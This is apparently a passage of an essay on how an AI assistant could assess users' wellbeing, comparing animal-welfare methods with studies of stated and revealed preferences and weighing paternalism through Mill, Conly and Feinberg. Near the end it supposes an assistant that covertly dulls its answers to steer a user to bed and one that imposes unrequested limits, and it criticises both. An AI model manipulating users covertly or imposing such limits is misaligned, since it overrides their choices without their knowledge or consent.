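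People may also want to please whoever is asking, or to appear to be coping. The OECD reports that wellbeing scores are higher on average over the phone than in person, and lowest in web surveys, though the difference may be small. If people exaggerate how well they are doing when they speak to an interviewer, that would explain the lower web scores, but not why phone scores are higher than in-person ones, so other factors must be involved. People may answer an assistant that chats like a friend more as they would answer an interviewer than as they would fill in a web form.

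### Reasons, plans and corrections

A man who keeps returning to a job he hates may look like a hen that keeps returning to a trap-nest, but he can explain that the job pays for a nursing course he will finish in June. Watching him would not be enough to reveal this plan, and the plan changes what his behaviour means. People often put up with something unpleasant now for a later benefit, and they can usually say what the benefit is.

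The reasons people give for their choices are not always accurate. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. Most people didn't notice the swap and explained why they had picked a face they had rejected. A reason someone gives for a passing preference may be made up. A plan to become a nurse is easier to check, because it should show up in other things the man says and does.

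An AI system can also learn more from people's choices than from their instructions. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 Americans to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then to write instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received each person's choices and another received the instructions. When people faced 13 new pairs, the copy with their choices predicted 74% of their decisions and the copy with their instructions predicted 71%. The AI predicted as well from two past choices as from the instructions.

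The instructions seem to have done worse because people struggle to write good ones. When Ellis and Huang had an AI write them instead, the instructions worked about as well as the choices. Choices worked better for about half of the people, instructions for a quarter, and the two did equally well for the rest. When people had to pick which copy should act for them, they chose the more accurate one about as often as they would have by guessing.

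The lottery experiment is good evidence that people can't always put their preferences into words, but it does not show that choices are a better guide to flourishing. The lotteries were for small sums, and participants wrote only one set of instructions, which no one asked them to clarify. A system could also predict a smoker's next cigarette perfectly without learning whether the smoker wants to quit.

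Researchers can compare stated preferences with choices in anything that produces both, including a language model. Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, asked three older Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let them explore four virtual rooms of letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, and the others held coding problems, repetitive tasks and hostile criticism. Claude Opus 4 took 42% of its letters from the room that matched its stated interests and Claude Sonnet 4 took 55%, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 took 26%, about the share expected by chance. When that room cost ten times as much to enter as the room of criticism, the share fell to 36% for Opus 4 and 28% for Sonnet 4. The models' answers to a wellbeing questionnaire were much less stable. Telling Opus 4 to put its answers in a code block raised its average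 score from 178 to 204, on a scale from 42 to 294. Tagliabue and Dung do not claim that the models have welfare, and a match between words and choices can't establish that they do, because training could have shaped both. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), which had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out, notes that people's stated preferences also differ systematically from their choices.

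A person can also tell an assessor that it has misunderstood. If an assistant takes a week of short messages as a sign of low mood, the user can reply that she has been typing with a broken wrist. A tiger can contradict its keeper only by behaving in a way the keeper did not expect. But a correction helps only if the assessor will accept it, so an assistant should know beforehand what answer would change its mind.

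When nobody asks a person about the signs an AI sees, those signs are like an animal's behaviour. If someone asks, the person can explain them, and the assessor can compare the explanation with the rest of the record.

### When people know that an AI is judging them

The signs of flourishing mislead for largely the same reasons in people as in animals. Choices depend on what else is on offer, both tend to prefer what is familiar, and a lack of visible distress is weak evidence that all is well. But people also mislead assessors in ways that other animals can't.

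Horses may hide a habit that carers have punished, but people can adjust their behaviour without having been punished, because they form beliefs about what an assessor wants. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) ran 12 studies with 13,342 participants and found that people presented themselves as more analytical when they expected an AI to assess them. In one study, 1,138 people used a seven-point scale to describe how they approach tasks. Those who expected an AI assessor averaged 5.85, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a human one. A group who expected no assessment also described themselves as less analytical than the AI group did, so expecting an AI assessor had apparently moved people away from how they ordinarily describe themselves.

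The differences were small, and the studies concerned job applications and college admissions, where people had something to gain. Someone chatting in the evening has less reason to perform, but that could change if the assistant acts on what it hears. If it cuts conversations short whenever users say they are lonely, those who want to keep talking will soon stop saying so, and the assistant will record less loneliness even if users are just as lonely as before.

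An AI system can also persuade the people it helps, which a keeper cannot do with a tiger. Most participants in the British advice trial said they had followed GPT-4o's recommendations. If an assistant has spent months telling someone how much progress they have made, they may repeat its opinion when it asks how they are. Browning's method of testing indicators against one another works only if their errors are independent. Here they would not be, because the assistant's influence could produce the cheerful messages, the high ratings and the self-report. A questionnaire with fixed wording, given by someone else, would be a better check.

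Trials are also harder to run with people. A zoo can take away a bear's puzzle feeder for a month to see what happens, but researchers need a person's agreement to take away their assistant. Those who agree may be the least attached to it, so researchers may learn little about the people who depend on it most. Participants know they are in a trial and may guess its purpose.

Technology companies can avoid these problems by experimenting on people without asking, but doing so wrongs those people. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw to test whether more cheerful or gloomier posts would affect what they wrote. The researchers treated acceptance of the site's general terms as consent. After a public outcry, the journal that published the results added a note of concern about whether users had properly consented. Researchers can avoid part of the difficulty by telling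 people they will receive one of several versions of an assistant, without saying which. This keeps the comparison between versions fair, but the volunteers may still not be typical of everyone else.

### Who decides

Even if an AI system overcame all these difficulties and could judge correctly what would make someone's life go better, justifying action on that judgment would require a further argument about authority, which the animal research does not supply. A keeper who knows what would benefit an animal may usually act without its agreement. Browning gives the example of putting a young animal through a painful medical procedure to prevent illness later in its life. A surgeon who is equally sure that an operation would help an adult still has to ask, and in many countries a competent adult may refuse even a blood transfusion that would save their life.

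Paternalism means interfering with someone's choices for their own good without their consent. The philosopher Sarah Conly defends some forms of it in *Against Autonomy* (2013). She argues that people make predictable errors that defeat their own aims. Most smokers want a long and healthy life, for example, so a government that banned cigarettes would help them get what they already want. The people in Ellis and Huang's experiment who couldn't tell which AI served them better made a minor error of this kind.

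A defender of paternalism can add that developers influence people whatever they do. Someone has to decide whether an assistant ends each conversation by inviting the user back, and either decision will affect how long people stay. Most people also accept paternalism towards children. VanderWeele and Teubner cite survey results in which more than 90% of the public opposed sexually explicit conversations between chatbots and minors. If a user looks for a way to commit suicide, VanderWeele and Teubner want the AI system to direct the user to mental health services, as search engines typically do.

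John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) makes the classic case against paternalism. Mill argued that adults know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else, so outsiders who interfere will usually do it badly. He allowed that we may seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, since the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is merely risky and the man knows it, Mill would leave the decision to him.

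This argument gets weaker as assessors get more accurate. An AI system that had read ten years of someone's messages might predict how they would feel after a divorce better than they could. Other objections to paternalism apply even when the outsider knows more. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's authority over their own life to a nation's sovereignty. A country may govern itself even if its neighbour would govern it better, and on Feinberg's view the same is true of a competent adult. If he is right, more accurate predictions would not give an AI system the right to make that adult's decisions.

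People can also value self-direction as part of living well. The questionnaire that Tagliabue and Dung adapted for language models was written for people and counts autonomy as one of six parts of wellbeing. On this view, interfering with someone's choices does harm, but a large enough improvement in their health could outweigh it. Someone who agrees with Feinberg would still object to the interference. Much of the disagreement about paternalism is therefore about whether authority over one's life is one good among others or a limit on what others may do for one's good.

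One possible compromise is to act on what a person would want if they knew more. Browning mentions this approach for people who prefer junk food or drugs, but finds it unconvincing for animals, because an otter that understood the distant consequences of its actions would be so unlike a real otter that its wishes would be a poor guide. The approach makes more sense for people, but it's open to abuse, because an assessor can attribute almost any wish to a better-informed version of someone. The assessor can at least test such a claim by giving the person the missing information and seeing whether they change their mind. If they don't, the assessor should accept their original preference.

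Arguments against paternalism are stronger against some actions than others. An assistant that tells a man he has mentioned exhaustion in nine of their last ten conversations leaves the decision to him. An assistant that refuses to talk after ten at night removes an option, but he can see the rule and complain about it or use a different assistant. If an assistant gradually makes its answers duller so that he will go to bed, he can't object, because he doesn't know what it is doing.

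Developers have a further reason for restraint, because a rule built into a popular assistant applies to millions of people with different lives, while a keeper who misjudges a tiger harms one animal. The company may also profit from some of its mistakes. VanderWeele and Teubner place part of the responsibility on users, who they think should regularly ask what sort of person they are becoming through the technology they use. An assistant can raise that question and let users answer it themselves.

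### An invented example

Carol is 61, lives alone and keeps accounts for small firms from home. For eight months she has talked with an AI assistant for about 40 minutes every evening. She is cheerful, often gives its answers a thumbs-up, and says she is content. In the early months she often mentioned singing in a choir on Thursdays, but she hasn't mentioned it since March.

| Lesson from animals | What it adds in Carol's case | What asking her adds |
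|---|---|---|
| One sign can have several causes | She may come back out of interest, habit or loneliness | Her own reason, which may be none of these |
| Absence of distress is weak evidence of a good life | Her cheerful messages don't settle the matter | Troubles she had not thought to mention |
| Differences between individuals are hard to interpret | The change since March matters more than whether she chats more than other users | Whether she left the choir or only stopped talking about it |
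| A choice depends on the other options | She may prefer the assistant only to an empty flat | What she would do with her evenings if she could |
| Animals can get used to poor conditions | She may be content because she now expects less | What she misses, and whether she minds |
| A carer with a stake in the answer may judge badly | The company benefits if she keeps coming back | Little, if only the assistant asks; more, if a friend does |

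The lessons in the left-hand column keep the assistant from concluding too quickly that Carol is flourishing or that she is lonely. To learn more, it has to ask her, preferably early in a conversation and in neutral words. "Do you still go to the choir?" is better than "You seem happy these days, don't you?"

She might reply that the choir now meets in the afternoon and she never misses it. She might add that she spends her evenings practising Portuguese with the assistant because her daughter has moved to Porto, and she hopes to spend next winter there. If so, the habit that looked like dependence is part of a plan. The assistant can partly check this, since its records will show whether they have been speaking Portuguese.

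Or she might say that she left the choir because she could no longer hear the other singers, and that she doesn't mind any more. The assistant has no grounds to conclude that she is secretly miserable, but she may have stopped minding because she thinks nothing can be done. The assistant could ask what she used to enjoy about singing and mention that a hearing test might help. If she has the test and still prefers quiet evenings at home, she has made an informed choice.

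If Carol goes back to the choir for a month, she will be running a small enrichment trial on herself. Unlike the bear with the puzzle feeder, she has agreed to it, knows what it is for and can stop when she likes. The result will still be uncertain, because one person's month can go well for many reasons. If she tells the assistant that she feels better, she may be saying so partly to thank it for the suggestion. A friend who sees her every week would be a useful second source, as long as Carol herself decides to ask.

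She might also say that her evenings are her own business. Unless she seems to be in immediate danger, the assistant should then drop the subject, even if it has good reason to think the choir would do her good.
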